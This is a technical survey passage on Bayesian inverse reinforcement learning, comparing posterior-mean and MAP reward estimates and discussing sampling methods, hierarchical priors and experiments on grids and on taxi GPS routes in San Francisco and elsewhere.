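Ramachandran and Amir preferred the posterior mean to the MAP estimate because they expected the posterior to have several peaks. Their theorem about planning with the mean reward concerns the expected policy loss, the value an apprentice loses by not knowing the true reward.

The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so its average over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. The policy that is optimal for the mean reward therefore has the highest average value in every state. The best achievable value under each reward does not depend on what the apprentice does, so this policy also has the smallest average loss.

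Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for every way of combining the losses in different states into one number, but their argument covers only the sum. If the apprentice minimizes the root of the summed squares, for example, it also matters whether losses in different states occur under the same rewards. The version for expected return is sound, and *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses it in a proof.

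Choi and Kim objected that the mean averages over infinitely many rewards that conflict with the expert's behaviour, so the policy it leads to can conflict with that behaviour too. Their example is a chain of five states, $s_1$ to $s_5$, with a discount factor of 0.9. Action $a_1$ moves the expert right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. Action $a_2$ always leads to $s_1$. The true reward is 0.1 in $s_1$, 1 in $s_5$ and 0 in between, and the expert always chooses $a_1$, which is optimal everywhere. The observer knows that the middle three rewards are 0 and must infer the other two, which lie between 0 and 1.

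Assume that a move off either end leaves the expert in place. An expert who starts in $s_1$ and always chooses $a_1$ then collects a discounted total of

$$2.74\,R(s_1) + 1.87\,R(s_5),$$

while one who keeps choosing $a_2$ stays in $s_1$ and collects $10R(s_1)$. Under the true reward these come to 2.14 and 1.00. In general, $a_1$ is the better choice in $s_1$ only if $R(s_5)$ is more than about 3.9 times $R(s_1)$, which holds for just 13 percent of the possible pairs of rewards.

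Choi and Kim found that the posterior mean lay outside this region, so an apprentice who plans with it chooses $a_2$ in $s_1$. With a uniform prior, the apprentice also chooses $a_2$ in $s_2$. The MAP reward gave the expert's policy with both priors.

A posterior over only two rewards shows what each approach optimizes. Suppose the true reward has probability 0.6, and a reward of 0.35 in $s_1$ and 0.25 in $s_5$ has probability 0.4. The mean reward is then 0.2 in $s_1$ and 0.7 in $s_5$, a ratio of 3.5.

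| Behaviour from $s_1$ | Return under 0.1 and 1 (probability 0.6) | Return under 0.35 and 0.25 (probability 0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose $a_1$ (MAP) | 2.14 | 1.43 | 1.86 |
| Stay in $s_1$ (mean) | 1.00 | 3.50 | 2.00 |

The MAP estimate gives the right policy here because the more probable reward happens to be the true one. But an observer does not know that, and under the observer's beliefs staying has the higher average return. The theorem and the counterexample are therefore compatible. The mean is best for an apprentice whose posterior is accurate and who wants the highest expected return, while the MAP estimate is the reward with the highest density and does not guarantee a high return.

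The mean depends on the total probability of the conflicting rewards, not on how many there are. The reward optimality region is convex, so the mean would lie inside it if the whole posterior did. The mean falls outside because the softmax gives mistakes some probability, and after only a few correct actions the posterior still puts a lot of probability on rewards under which those actions were mistakes. As the observer sees the same optimal actions repeatedly, the posterior concentrates near 0 in $s_1$ and 1 in $s_5$, and the mean moves into the region.

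Choi and Kim's first prior also favoured the MAP estimate more than they suggest. They used Gaussians centred on the true rewards, with a standard deviation of 1, and wrote that the prior mean equals the true reward. But cutting the Gaussians off at 0 and 1 moves their means to about 0.47 and 0.54. Only the prior's peak stays at the true reward, and the MAP estimate uses the peak. The uniform prior gives a fairer comparison, and the MAP policy was also right under that prior.

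### Evidence from larger problems

Choi and Kim then compared the two estimates on grids of 576 and 1,024 cells, divided into square regions with one reward weight each. They gave each program ten trajectories of 50 steps from an optimal expert and averaged the results over ten such data sets. The table shows how much value an apprentice lost by following the learned policy. They drew the true weights from the distribution labeled "Gaussian".

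| States | Weights | Mean, uniform prior | MAP, uniform prior | Mean, Gaussian prior | MAP, Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 36 | 1.38 | 0.13 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| 576 | 144 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 576 | 576 | – | 1.06 | – | 0.40 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 0.35 | 1.63 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 1,024 | 256 | 2.24 | 1.34 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | – | 2.17 | – | 0.87 |

Choi and Kim reported no sampling results where every cell had its own weight (shown as dashes), which matters for the question of cost. Where they could compare the MAP estimate with sampling, they called the MAP estimate consistently better. That is true with the Gaussian prior, but with the uniform prior the MAP estimate lost more value than sampling in one of the four cases, and its weights were further from the true ones in all four.

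In theory, the exact posterior mean loses the least on average when the true weights come from the prior and the likelihood is accurate. The results with the Gaussian prior seem to contradict this theorem, but the likelihood was not accurate, because this expert never made the mistakes that the softmax predicts. The sampler may also have stopped before reaching the true mean. The experiment is a useful comparison of two programs as people would actually run them, but it does not settle which estimate is better in principle.

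A simulated car race with 3,150 states and only five reward weights gave a similar result. For an expert who liked speed, the true weight on high velocity was 0.1, the mean estimate was 0.32 and the MAP estimate was 0.29. The small difference between the two estimates had a large effect on the driving. The expert reached the goal in 20 steps on average, the MAP policy in 25 and the mean policy in 33, because the mean policy spent longer on the track at high speed. For a second expert who preferred to drive slowly, both methods recovered the right policy.

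### Sampling only near the demonstrations

Michini and How kept the random walk but focused it on fewer states. If all the demonstrations are in one corner of the environment, they provide little information about rewards in the opposite corner, yet PolicyWalk proposes changes to those rewards just as often.

*Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration* (Michini, 2013) describes the method in detail. The user supplies a kernel, a function that scores how similar two states are. The program adds up each state's similarity to the states in the demonstrations and scales the totals so that the highest is 1. Before each move, it picks a state at random and keeps it with a probability equal to its score. If it rejects the state, it picks again. It changes the reward and solves the planning problem only after it has kept a state. The rewards of low-scoring states hardly ever change,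 so the program starts them at the prior's most probable value.

A second modification, a cooling schedule, raises the ratio of posterior densities to a power before the program decides whether to accept a move, which makes the walk favour high peaks. Michini tested both changes on a 15-by-15 grid with five rooms, using 100 demonstrations of 50 steps each. The original algorithm's policy settled after about 600 moves. Cooling alone made this about three times faster, and cooling with the kernel about ten times faster. The kernel versions also ended up disagreeing with the expert about half as often. With a narrow kernel, which confined changes almost entirely to visited states, the policy settled sooner than with a wide one, but the result explained the demonstrations less well.

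These figures measure how fast the policy settles. Sampling the posterior takes much longer. With 225 states, 600 moves change each reward fewer than three times on average, far too few to explore its range. The cooling schedule also raised the posterior to a power that started at 25 and increased. At a power of 25, the walk accepts a reward half as probable as the current one about once in 30 million tries, so it is practically a hill climb and its samples do not represent the posterior.

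The kernel reduces the number of coordinates in the formula for the amount of computation, but each move still requires planning in the whole environment. Bajgar and colleagues later counted the method, along with PolicyWalk, among the samplers whose steps take much more computation than those of their own sampler. The kernel method also misrepresents the uncertainty in unvisited states. The demonstrations barely constrain the reward in these states, so PolicyWalk's estimates "wander" there, which Michini noted slows convergence. The kernel method leaves such a reward fixed at one value, so an observer deciding where to request a demonstration would see no uncertainty where it is greatest.

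### Splitting a demonstration into subgoals

A second 2012 paper by Michini and How, *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the number of planning problems instead. They assumed that an expert pursues a series of simple subgoals and that each observed action belongs to one of them. A subgoal's reward function is positive in a single state and zero everywhere else.

The program does not need the number of subgoals in advance. Its prior, the Chinese restaurant process, assigns actions to groups one at a time. The $i$-th action joins a group that already has $c$ members with probability $c/(i-1+\kappa)$ and starts a new group with probability $\kappa/(i-1+\kappa)$, so a small $\kappa$ favours few subgoals. The sampler alternates between reassigning actions to groups and choosing a new subgoal for each group, using the usual softmax to compute how likely the actions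 are under each choice.

The method saves time by allowing only states that the expert visited as subgoals. The program can then solve one planning problem for each visited state, store the Q-values and sample for any length of time without planning again. On a 20-by-20 grid with five demonstrations of 15 actions, it solves at most 75 planning problems. Michini measured 15.3 seconds for this preparation and 0.21 seconds for each of the 10 iterations that followed, or 17.4 seconds in total. Bayesian IRL took 3.27 seconds per iteration and 344 seconds in total. Two non-Bayesian methods that return a single reward took 17 and 24 seconds. The new method was therefore about 20 times faster than Bayesian IRL, but only about as fast as the non-Bayesian methods. Its advantage shrinks as the demonstrations cover more states.

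The method also handles an expert who visits four places in turn and returns to the start, which no simple reward function on the same states can explain. It samples from a distribution over subgoals and groupings, but Michini and How take the most probable combination as the answer. Even the full set of samples would cover only the uncertainty about which visited states were goals, and not other possible preferences, such as a driver's mild dislike of hills.

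Each of those planning problems still covers the whole environment, so Michini also tried planning only around the demonstrations. The program starts with the visited states and their immediate neighbours, computes their values, and simulates an agent that acts on those values. It adds any new states the agent reaches and repeats until the agent reaches no new ones. On grids with more than 1,000 cells, this was roughly ten times faster than value iteration over every cell, and the learned policies were only slightly worse. Michini estimated that full value iteration would take weeks on the largest grid, which had a million cells.

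For continuous problems such as flying a quadrotor, Michini replaced the Q-values with a simple controller and scored each observed action by its distance from the controller's choice. This removes planning, but the controller's quality limits the quality of the answer. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) approximates the reward locally for large continuous environments, where computing even one full policy is impractical.

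### Nonlinear rewards from Gaussian processes

Using a few features reduces the number of coordinates, but a weighted sum of features cannot express every preference. A driver may be happy to go fast except near a police car, so the worth of speed depends on another feature. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, addressed this in 2011 with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives similar outputs to similar inputs. The correlation between the rewards of two states depends on the distance between their features:

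$$k(x_i,x_j) = v\exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_m \lambda_m (x_{im}-x_{jm})^2\Big).$$

Here $v$ sets how much rewards vary overall, and $\lambda_m$ sets how much feature $m$ matters. The program uses the demonstrations to learn $v$, each $\lambda_m$, and the rewards at a chosen set of points. It then estimates the rewards of all other states from these.

A Gaussian process normally gives a range of possible rewards for each of the other states, wider for states that differ more from the chosen points. Including that range in the likelihood would require an integral with no closed form. Levine and colleagues removed the integral by setting the variance to zero, which gives each state its most likely reward. They then searched for the most probable values with a gradient method, restarting it several times from random points because it could get stuck at local peaks. The method produces a point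 estimate, even though it uses a distribution over functions.

With $n$ chosen points, each step of the search builds and inverts an $n$-by-$n$ matrix, which takes on the order of $n^3$ operations. Levine and colleagues used the visited states and some random ones instead of every state, which made this part of the work grow only linearly with the size of the environment. The program still has to solve a planning problem for each reward it tries. Levine and colleagues used the maximum entropy model of the expert, which replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smooth function, so the kinks that Choi and Kim had to deal with do not arise.

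Levine and colleagues first tested the method on 32-by-32 grids scattered with coloured objects. The true reward was positive near two colours together, negative near the first colour alone and zero elsewhere. With 16 or more example paths, the method learned rewards that performed as well as the true one, while linear methods did worse. In a highway simulator with the police rule, its advantage was largest when they applied the learned reward to new stretches of road. They had chosen both tests to be hard for linear methods, and expected little difference where good features are already known.

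They also pointed out that the variance they had discarded could support cautious policies and requests for further demonstrations.

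## Hierarchical Bayesian IRL on taxi routes, 2008 to 2015

Most of the methods above ran on grids and simulators, where the researchers chose the true reward. Taxi drivers are a harder test because nobody knows their true preferences and a road network can have hundreds of thousands of states. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) set the task of learning drivers' road preferences from recorded trips, then predicting their turns and routes. Choi and Kim later applied Bayesian IRL to the same task.

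Ziebart and colleagues gave GPS loggers to 25 taxi drivers and recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving over three months. They modeled the road network as an MDP with more than 300,000 road segments as states and more than 900,000 possible moves between segments as actions. The transitions are deterministic, since a driver who turns onto a street ends up on it. They matched the noisy GPS readings to segments, split the record into trips, and trained their model on 80 percent of them.

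### A point estimate from maximum entropy

In this model, the cost of a route is a weighted sum of its features, such as miles of highway and number of hard left turns. Cheaper routes are more likely:

$$P(\text{route}) = \frac{e^{-\text{cost}(\text{route})}}{\sum_{\text{route}'} e^{-\text{cost}(\text{route}')}}.$$

The sum runs over all routes between the origin and the destination. There are far too many to list, but two passes over the map can compute the sum. The backward pass gives the destination a total of 1. For every other segment, it multiplies $e^{-\text{cost}}$ of each possible next move by the total of the segment that move leads to, then adds the results. The forward pass does the same from the origin. Together, the passes give the expected number of times a driver makes each move under the model. If the predicted interstate mileage is higher than the drivers' actual mileage,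 the program raises the cost of interstates. It keeps adjusting until the predicted and actual mileages roughly agree.

Each training trip therefore requires a computation over the whole network, similar to value iteration but with sums instead of maxima. The log-likelihood has only one peak, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a lower peak, as it can when the likelihood uses a softmax over optimal Q-values.

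The two models can also make different predictions about what a driver will do. Suppose turning left leads to a single route with a cost of 3, and turning right leads to ten routes with a cost of 4 each. The softmax with $\beta = 1$ compares only the best route on each side and gives "left" a probability of 73 percent. Maximum entropy counts all eleven routes and gives it 21 percent. Google later built a routing method that includes both models as special cases.

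Ziebart and colleagues' model predicted 93.2 percent of turns correctly at intersections with more than one option. The best model based on the frequencies of past turns was right 86.2 percent of the time. The predicted routes matched 82.6 percent of the distance the drivers covered, compared with 72.5 percent for the route with the shortest estimated travel time. Without information about traffic and the time of day, the model's accuracy on turns fell to 91.0 percent.

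The model had a weight for each segment as well as for the shared features, to allow for things the map does not record. It had more than 300,000 weights in total, and the program returned a single value for each. A penalty on large weights, equivalent to a Gaussian prior, kept the model from fitting the training trips too closely. The researchers used Bayes' rule to compute a distribution over the destination of an unfinished trip, but they held the weights fixed.

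### Priors on the prior

Choi and Kim applied Bayesian IRL to taxi routes with a model that estimates the rationality coefficient $\beta$ and the mean and spread of the prior on each reward weight. Users of their 2011 method had to choose these values themselves. If $\beta$ is too low, the model predicts mistakes from an expert who makes none, and if it is too high, the model infers preferences from careless mistakes.

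A hierarchical prior treats these settings as unknowns with priors of their own. With the values that Choi and Kim used in all their experiments, the model is

$$\beta \sim \text{Gamma}(1,1), \qquad \lambda_d \sim \text{Gamma}(1,1), \qquad \mu_d \sim \mathcal N(0, 1/\lambda_d), \qquad w_d \sim \mathcal N(\mu_d, 1/\lambda_d).$$

Here $w_d$ is the weight of feature $d$, $\mu_d$ is its prior mean, and $\lambda_d$ is its precision, the reciprocal of the variance. A gamma distribution covers the positive numbers, and this one has density $e^{-\beta}$ and a mean of 1. Statisticians call the joint distribution of $\mu_d$ and $\lambda_d$ a normal-gamma distribution. Choi and Kim chose it because it lets them integrate out both quantities exactly, which leaves

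$$P(w_d) \propto \left(1 + \frac{w_d^2}{4}\right)^{-3/2}.$$

This is a Student's t distribution, which has much heavier tails than a Gaussian. Under a standard Gaussian prior, the density at a weight of 5 is about 4 millionths of the density at 0. Under the hierarchical prior it is 5 percent of the density at 0, so the program can accept a few large weights if they fit the demonstrations.

The prior on the weights is less hierarchical than its name suggests. In most hierarchical models, many quantities share one unknown mean and precision, which the program can estimate from all of them together. Here each weight has its own mean and precision. Integrating these out leaves the same fixed prior on every weight, so learning about one weight gives no information about another through the prior. The model also has no level for individual drivers, so all of them share the same weights and the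 same $\beta$ in the taxi experiment.

Choi and Kim then look for the weights and the $\beta$ that together have the highest posterior density. Apart from a constant, the function to maximize is

$$\sum_{(s,a)} \log P(a|s,w,\beta) \;-\; \beta \;-\; \frac{3}{2}\sum_d \log\left(1 + \frac{w_d^2}{4}\right).$$

The gradient for the weights comes from their 2011 method. The derivative for $\beta$ is

$$\sum_{(s,a)} \Big(Q^*(s,a) - \sum_{a'} P(a'|s,w,\beta)\, Q^*(s,a')\Big) - 1.$$

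Each observed action pushes $\beta$ up if its Q-value is above the model's expected Q-value, and down if it is below. The $-1$ comes from the prior. In the two-state example with reward 1 and $\beta = 1$, an observed "go" contributes 0.26 and an observed "stay" contributes $-0.64$. With the reward held fixed and no "stay" actions, it takes four "go" actions to raise $\beta$ above 1. Planning for the current weights already produces the Q-values, so estimating $\beta$ adds almost no computation.

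The estimate of $\beta$ is not a pure measure of the expert's skill, because the likelihood depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the weights. The priors alone determine how the product divides. At any joint peak they balance when

$$\beta = 3\sum_d \frac{w_d^2}{w_d^2 + 4}.$$

Each weight adds less than 3 to the sum, so a model with 20 weights cannot return a $\beta$ above 60, even for a flawless expert, and the weights have to grow instead. This matters little for predicting turns, which depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the weights, but the $\beta$ values of two experts are not comparable across models with different numbers of features.

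### Tests on grids

Choi and Kim first tested the model on grids of up to 24 by 24 cells, divided into two-by-two regions with one weight each. The largest grid had 576 states and 144 weights, and the program received 240 trajectories of 48 steps for it. About 30 percent of the regions had a nonzero reward, drawn from a standard Gaussian, and each action failed with probability 0.3. Choi and Kim averaged the results over 20 runs and measured how much value an apprentice would lose by following the learned policy.

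When the expert acted optimally, the hierarchical model lost significantly less value than the 2011 method, which used $\beta = 1$ and a standard Gaussian prior. Choi and Kim attribute this to the model's ability to adapt. They report that it estimated a $\beta$ far above 1 because the expert made no mistakes. The hierarchical model did almost as well as maximum-entropy IRL, which was then one of the best methods available.

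They also simulated two kinds of imperfect expert. The first chose at random among all actions whose Q-values were within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. The hierarchical model did best at every margin. The 2011 method beat maximum entropy when the margin was large and lost to it when the margin was small, as one would expect of a method that assumes a fixed rate of mistakes. When the margin was large, all three methods learned better policies than the expert's own.

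The second expert planned only a limited number of steps ahead. No method did better than this expert, and the hierarchical model again roughly tied with maximum entropy. A short planning horizon produces mistakes that depend on how far away the reward is, and adjusting $\beta$ cannot reproduce that pattern. The advantage of learning $\beta$ therefore depends on the expert making mistakes that the softmax can describe.

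The differences were also harder to see in the share of actions predicted correctly, a cruder measure that counts harmless and disastrous deviations equally. The taxi experiment had to use measures of this kind because nobody knows a real driver's true reward.

Choi and Kim included a sampler that estimated the posterior mean under the same model as the 2011 method. The sampler's estimate lost more value than either gradient method's, and they concluded that the MAP estimate is more effective than the mean. But they ran the gradient methods until the estimates converged, and stopped the sampler after 20,000 iterations. If each iteration changed one weight, as in PolicyWalk, each of the 144 weights had about 139 moves. With steps of 0.05, a random walk would typically end about 0.6 from where it started, while the nonzero true weights had a standard deviation of 1. The rough count given earlier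 for 144 coordinates was 230,000 moves. The sampler's poor result may therefore partly reflect incomplete mixing. This is an inference from the number of iterations, and a sampler with longer steps would have moved farther.

### The San Francisco experiment

For the taxi experiment, Choi and Kim used GPS traces from San Francisco. They selected 1,861 trips by 20 of the 500 taxis in the set, which covered 4,335 miles in total, or about 2.3 miles per trip. The road network came from OpenStreetMap and had 13,723 intersections and 20,518 road segments. As in the 2008 study, the segments were the states and the possible turns were the actions.

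A taxi driver's destination changes with every fare, so no single MDP can describe all the trips. Choi and Kim gave each trip its own MDP, in which the destination is an absorbing state with a reward of zero and every other move has a negative reward. The best policy is then the cheapest route to that destination. All the MDPs share the same weights:

$$R_g(s,a) = \sum_d w_d\,\phi_d(s,a) \quad \text{for } s \neq g, \qquad w_d < 0,$$

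where $g$ is the destination and $\phi_d(s,a)$ is the value of feature $d$. The features describe the type of road, the speed limit, the number of lanes, and whether the segment is one-way, a tunnel or a bridge, all multiplied by the segment's length. Six more features record the angle of the turn, from a hard left to a U-turn. Counting each category separately, there are 20 weights.

Suppose a mile of highway has a weight of −1, a mile of primary street −1.5 and a hard left turn −0.5. A route with two miles of highway and two hard left turns then has a total reward of −3.0, and a route with 1.8 miles of primary street and no hard left turns has −2.7. Where the routes separate, a driver with $\beta = 1$ takes the better one 57 percent of the time, and a driver with $\beta = 10$ takes it 95 percent of the time. If many drivers take the highway anyway, the program can make the weight on highways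 or hard left turns less negative, or lower $\beta$. Trips with other combinations of roads and turns help distinguish these explanations.

Choi and Kim divided the trips into four parts and predicted each part with weights learned from the other three. They measured the share of correct turns at intersections and the share of the distance on the correct segments. The hierarchical model was the most accurate, and the 2011 MAP method also beat all the non-Bayesian methods.

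Maximum-entropy IRL did worse than a simple heuristic. The heuristic counts how often the drivers used each feature, scales the counts, and subtracts the largest from each, so that common features get a small penalty and rare ones a large penalty. It requires no planning until it predicts a route. Choi and Kim attribute its success to the deterministic roads and the small number of features. With 20 weights, a simple count can work fairly well even on 20,518 states, so a large network does not necessarily make the problem hard.

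### Why the computation was feasible

Planning on the road network takes less computation than its size suggests. With three possible turns per segment, as in the 2008 network, one sweep of value iteration takes about 62,000 operations, compared with 1.3 billion if every segment could lead to every other. Because the roads are deterministic and every move has a negative reward, planning is a shortest-path problem. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method, works outward from the destination and settles each segment once, so it needs no repeated sweeps.

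Deterministic roads also make the gradient simpler to compute. In general, this requires inverting a matrix, which takes about 9 trillion operations for 20,518 states. On a road map, the derivative of a route's total reward with respect to a weight is the amount of that weight's feature on the route. The highway route in the example above has two miles of highway and two hard left turns, so its derivative is 2 for each of those weights. A program can therefore get the gradient by adding up features along the best routes.

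The shared features reduce the number of unknowns from 20,518 to 20, but any change in the weights can still change the best routes to every destination. The program therefore has to plan for each destination again whenever it tries new weights, and there are about 1,396 destinations when three quarters of the trips are used for training.

The choice of a MAP estimate made the most difference on the taxi data. Gradient ascent might evaluate a hundred sets of weights before it stops, whereas the sampler in the grid tests ran for 20,000 iterations. Running that many iterations on the taxi data would have required solving about 28 million planning problems, without reusing earlier results. Choi and Kim did not attempt this, and their hierarchical study gives no posterior over taxi rewards.

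The table below gives rough estimates for one of the four training sets, assuming 10 milliseconds per planning problem on a single processor and 100 steps for gradient ascent. The last row uses the earlier figure of 1,600 moves per coordinate.

| Method | Sets of weights tried | Planning problems | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 20 weights | 100 | 140,000 | 23 minutes |
| MCMC, 20 weights | 20,000 | 28 million | 3 days |
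| MCMC, one reward per segment | 33 million | 46 billion | 15 years |

On these assumptions, sampling the 20 weights would have been slow but possible, especially since a program can plan for different destinations in parallel. It could also save work by planning once for trips that share a destination and by keeping the old routes when they are still the best. It is less clear whether 20,000 steps would have been enough. If the posterior were flat and the sampler changed one weight at a time, they would yield only one or two effective samples. A posterior based on more than a thousand trips is much narrower than the prior, so a sampler that started near the peak with well-chosen steps should do better. Sampling a separate reward for each segment would have been infeasible.

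*Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* describes the taxi study as an exception in a field that usually tests Bayesian IRL on grids of no more than 1,000 states. The study's environment was unusually large, but its method returned only a point estimate. In 2008, maximum entropy IRL had already produced point estimates on a road network about 15 times as large. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used 19,359 taxi trips on a Porto network similar in size to the 2008 one, with 292,604 road segments.

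### Sampling combinations of road features

In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Choi and Kim sampled a posterior on taxi data, though for fewer trips. They wanted to learn which combinations of features matter, since drivers may mind a turn much more on a highway than on a side street.

The program builds new features, such as "highway and not straight", by joining basic ones with "and" and "not". It does not fix the number of combinations in advance. Its prior, the Indian buffet process, assigns basic features to combinations one at a time. The $m$-th feature joins each existing combination of $c$ members with probability $c/m$. It also starts a random number of new combinations, $\alpha/m$ on average, where $\alpha$ controls the total number. A further prior favours using few basic features.

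The sampler repeatedly updates whether each basic feature is used, which combinations it belongs to, whether it is negated, and what weight each combination has. On the coloured-object grids of Levine and colleagues, where the true reward followed two rules, the sampler described the reward with four features, while an older method that also built combinations used 21.

The taxi data consisted of 500 trips by 10 San Francisco taxis on a network of 20,531 segments. Choi and Kim trained each method on four fifths of the trips and tested it on the rest.

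| Method | Correct turns (%) | Correct distance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.06 | 32.91 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 80.27 | 42.80 |
| Heuristic based on counts | 83.79 | 43.42 |
| MAP estimate, basic features | 84.97 | 46.87 |
| Learned combinations, best sample | 86.22 | 48.42 |
| Learned combinations, posterior mean | 86.28 | 48.70 |

The heuristic beat maximum entropy here too, clearly on turns but by less than the standard error on distance. Learning feature combinations widened the posterior mean's lead over the MAP estimate with basic features by 1.3 percentage points on turns and 1.8 on distance. The posterior mean and the single best sample performed about equally well, with differences smaller than their standard errors.

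The accuracy of maximum entropy is far below the 93.2 and 82.6 percent that Ziebart and colleagues reported, but the two studies are hard to compare. The 2008 model had a weight for each segment and information about traffic, which the San Francisco version lacked. The roads may also matter, because a street grid has many routes of almost equal length, and a model can pick the wrong one even with the driver's preferences correctly estimated. The shortest path matched only a third of the distance in San Francisco, while the fastest route matched nearly three quarters in the earlier study.

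The learned features are easy to interpret. Hard left turns had the most negative weight, −2.40, followed by most turns on a highway, at −1.98. The exception was soft right turns, which lead to exit ramps. Drivers also preferred primary streets to highways, which Choi and Kim attribute to the short trips, 2.27 miles on average.

Sampling combinations requires a lot of planning. With 18 basic features and the nine combinations in the final result, one round of the sampler considers up to 369 changes. Each change that affects the reward requires planning for all 400 training trips, so a round can require solving up to about 148,000 planning problems. Choi and Kim do not report the number of rounds or the running time, so it is hard to judge how well the sampler covered the posterior. They used its samples only to compute the two point estimates in the table and did not report how uncertain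 the weights were.

### Later Bayesian models of road trips

Two later studies computed a distribution for real traffic by making planning easier. Kohjima, Matsubayashi and Sawada (2017), in *Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Solvable MDP*, changed the model of the driver. In a linearly solvable MDP, a car has a passive probability $\bar p_{jk}$ of moving from place $j$ to place $k$. The driver can change these probabilities directly but pays a cost that grows with the size of the change. The best choice then has an explicit formula:

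$$p^*_{jk} = \frac{\bar p_{jk}\, e^{-\gamma v_k}}{\sum_l \bar p_{jl}\, e^{-\gamma v_l}},$$

where $v_k$ is the expected total cost from place $k$ onward. The likelihood depends on the values $v$ and the passive probabilities, and not on the cost of each place. The program can therefore infer the values straight from the observed moves and compute the costs once at the end, from

$$r_j = v_j + \log \sum_k \bar p_{jk}\, e^{-\gamma v_k}.$$

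For example, suppose a place with a value of 2.25 has two neighbours with values of 1 and 2, equal passive probabilities and $\gamma = 0.9$. The driver goes to the neighbour with a value of 1 71 percent of the time, and the formula gives the current place a cost of 1.0. The program can evaluate a candidate without solving a planning problem.

Kohjima and colleagues also inferred the passive probabilities, which creates a new ambiguity. The model fits the data perfectly if the cost of every place is zero and the passive probabilities equal the observed ones, so a prior has to rule this out. They gave all the values one shared precision and learned it from the data, which makes their prior hierarchical in the usual sense. They used variational inference to approximate the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each value. The fit mostly converged within 50 iterations, though the precisions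 took more than 200.

They applied the method to trips that users of a navigation app had made in a district of Yokohama, with separate costs for three periods of the day. It predicted moves on a later day better than a method that assumed uniform passive probabilities. However, it gains speed by describing uncertainty less accurately. Adding a constant to all the values changes no decision, so the values are positively correlated in the true posterior, and independent Gaussians cannot represent that correlation. The prior also applies to the values instead of the costs, which makes it harder to express beliefs such as "most places have about the same cost". The model doesn't include each trip's destination, so it describes which places attract drivers at a given time of day more than which roads they prefer.

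*Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) kept the destinations and sampled the posterior by MCMC, but on a much smaller network. Its states are 272 roadside number-plate scanners in Fortaleza, Brazil, and its data covered 48,920 trips on a Friday between 4 and 8 p.m. In the model, drivers always choose the best option but know things the observer does not, such as a blocked lane ahead. If these unseen influences follow a Gumbel distribution and there is no discounting, the model is the same as maximum-entropy IRL.

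The reward had only two weights, one for distance and one for travel time. The sampler ran for 10,000 iterations and recomputed the values for every destination each time, so it solved at most 2.7 million planning problems. The estimate for the San Francisco data is ten times as high, for a network with 75 times as many states. The researchers started the sampler near the peak, which they had found by optimization, and it settled within a few iterations. The posterior mean was 13.67 for time and almost zero for distance, so these rush-hour drivers apparently cared about time and hardly about distance.

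The program predicted a driver's next sensor by averaging over the posterior samples and possible destinations. It was right 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 58.7 percent for always choosing the sensor with the shortest travel time. A table of how often drivers had moved between each pair of sensors reached 74.1 percent, but it has more than 73,000 possible entries, while the reward has two weights. With about 39,000 training trips and two weights, the posterior is probably so narrow that a point estimate would have predicted almost as well.

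The researchers suggested drawing each driver's weights from a shared distribution so that drivers could differ. The San Francisco model does not do this, and if it did, the sampler would have to explore a separate set of weights for every driver.

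## Richer models of the expert multiply the cost, 2012 to 2026

The San Francisco models gave every taxi driver the same weights and assumed that each driver chose one turn at a time. Real drivers have different preferences, and many head for a familiar street without comparing all the routes. A model can allow for either difference, but the program then has to infer more unknowns along with the reward.

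### Several experts with different rewards

In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), Choi and Kim jointly sorted trajectories into groups and inferred one reward function per group. This is useful when, for example, a company has pooled trips from many drivers without recording who drove. A single reward fitted to all the trips is an average that may not describe any driver, while a separate reward for each trip is based on very little data.

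Their model, a Dirichlet process mixture, sets no limit on the number of groups. It assigns whole trajectories to groups by the Chinese restaurant process, the prior that Michini and How used for subgoals. As before, a larger $\kappa$ makes new groups more likely. The posterior covers the assignments $c$ and the reward weights $w_k$ of every group:

$$P(c, w_1, \dots, w_K | D) \propto P(c) \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(w_k)\, P(D_k | w_k),$$

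where $D_k$ contains the trajectories in group $k$. If the observer knew the grouping, this would be $K$ separate Bayesian IRL problems. But there are about 52 trillion ways to group just 20 trajectories.

Each sweep of the sampler has two parts. First, the program draws a proposed group from the prior for each trajectory in turn. If the group is new, the program also draws weights for it from the prior and solves the planning problem with those weights. It then accepts or rejects the proposal by applying the usual MCMC rule to the ratio of the trajectory's likelihoods under the proposed and current groups.

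Second, the program proposes new weights for each group:

$$w' = w + \frac{\tau^2}{2} \nabla \log f(w) + \tau\epsilon,$$

where $f$ is the group's posterior density up to a constant, $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\tau$ sets the step size. The gradient comes from Choi and Kim's 2011 method. In the two-state example with a Gaussian prior, a proposal from reward 1 with $\tau = 0.5$ is centred on −0.03 in A and 0.91 in B, with noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to each. PolicyWalk changes one reward at a time in a random direction, whereas this sampler changes all the weights at once and leans towards more probable ones. The acceptance rule corrects for the lean, so the samples still follow the posterior.

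With 20 trajectories and $\kappa = 5$, the program proposes a new group for each trajectory with probability 5/24, or about four new groups per sweep on average. If two groups already exist, the program solves about six planning problems per sweep. That number hardly grows with more trajectories, because the expected number of proposed new groups never exceeds $\kappa$ when $\kappa \geq 1$.

The number of sweeps is harder to keep down. The program draws a new group's weights from the prior without regard to the trajectory that would join the group, so they rarely fit it. If those weights make each of 40 actions 20 percent less probable than the current group's weights do, the program accepts the move about once in 7,500 tries. A good fit also becomes rarer as the number of weights grows.

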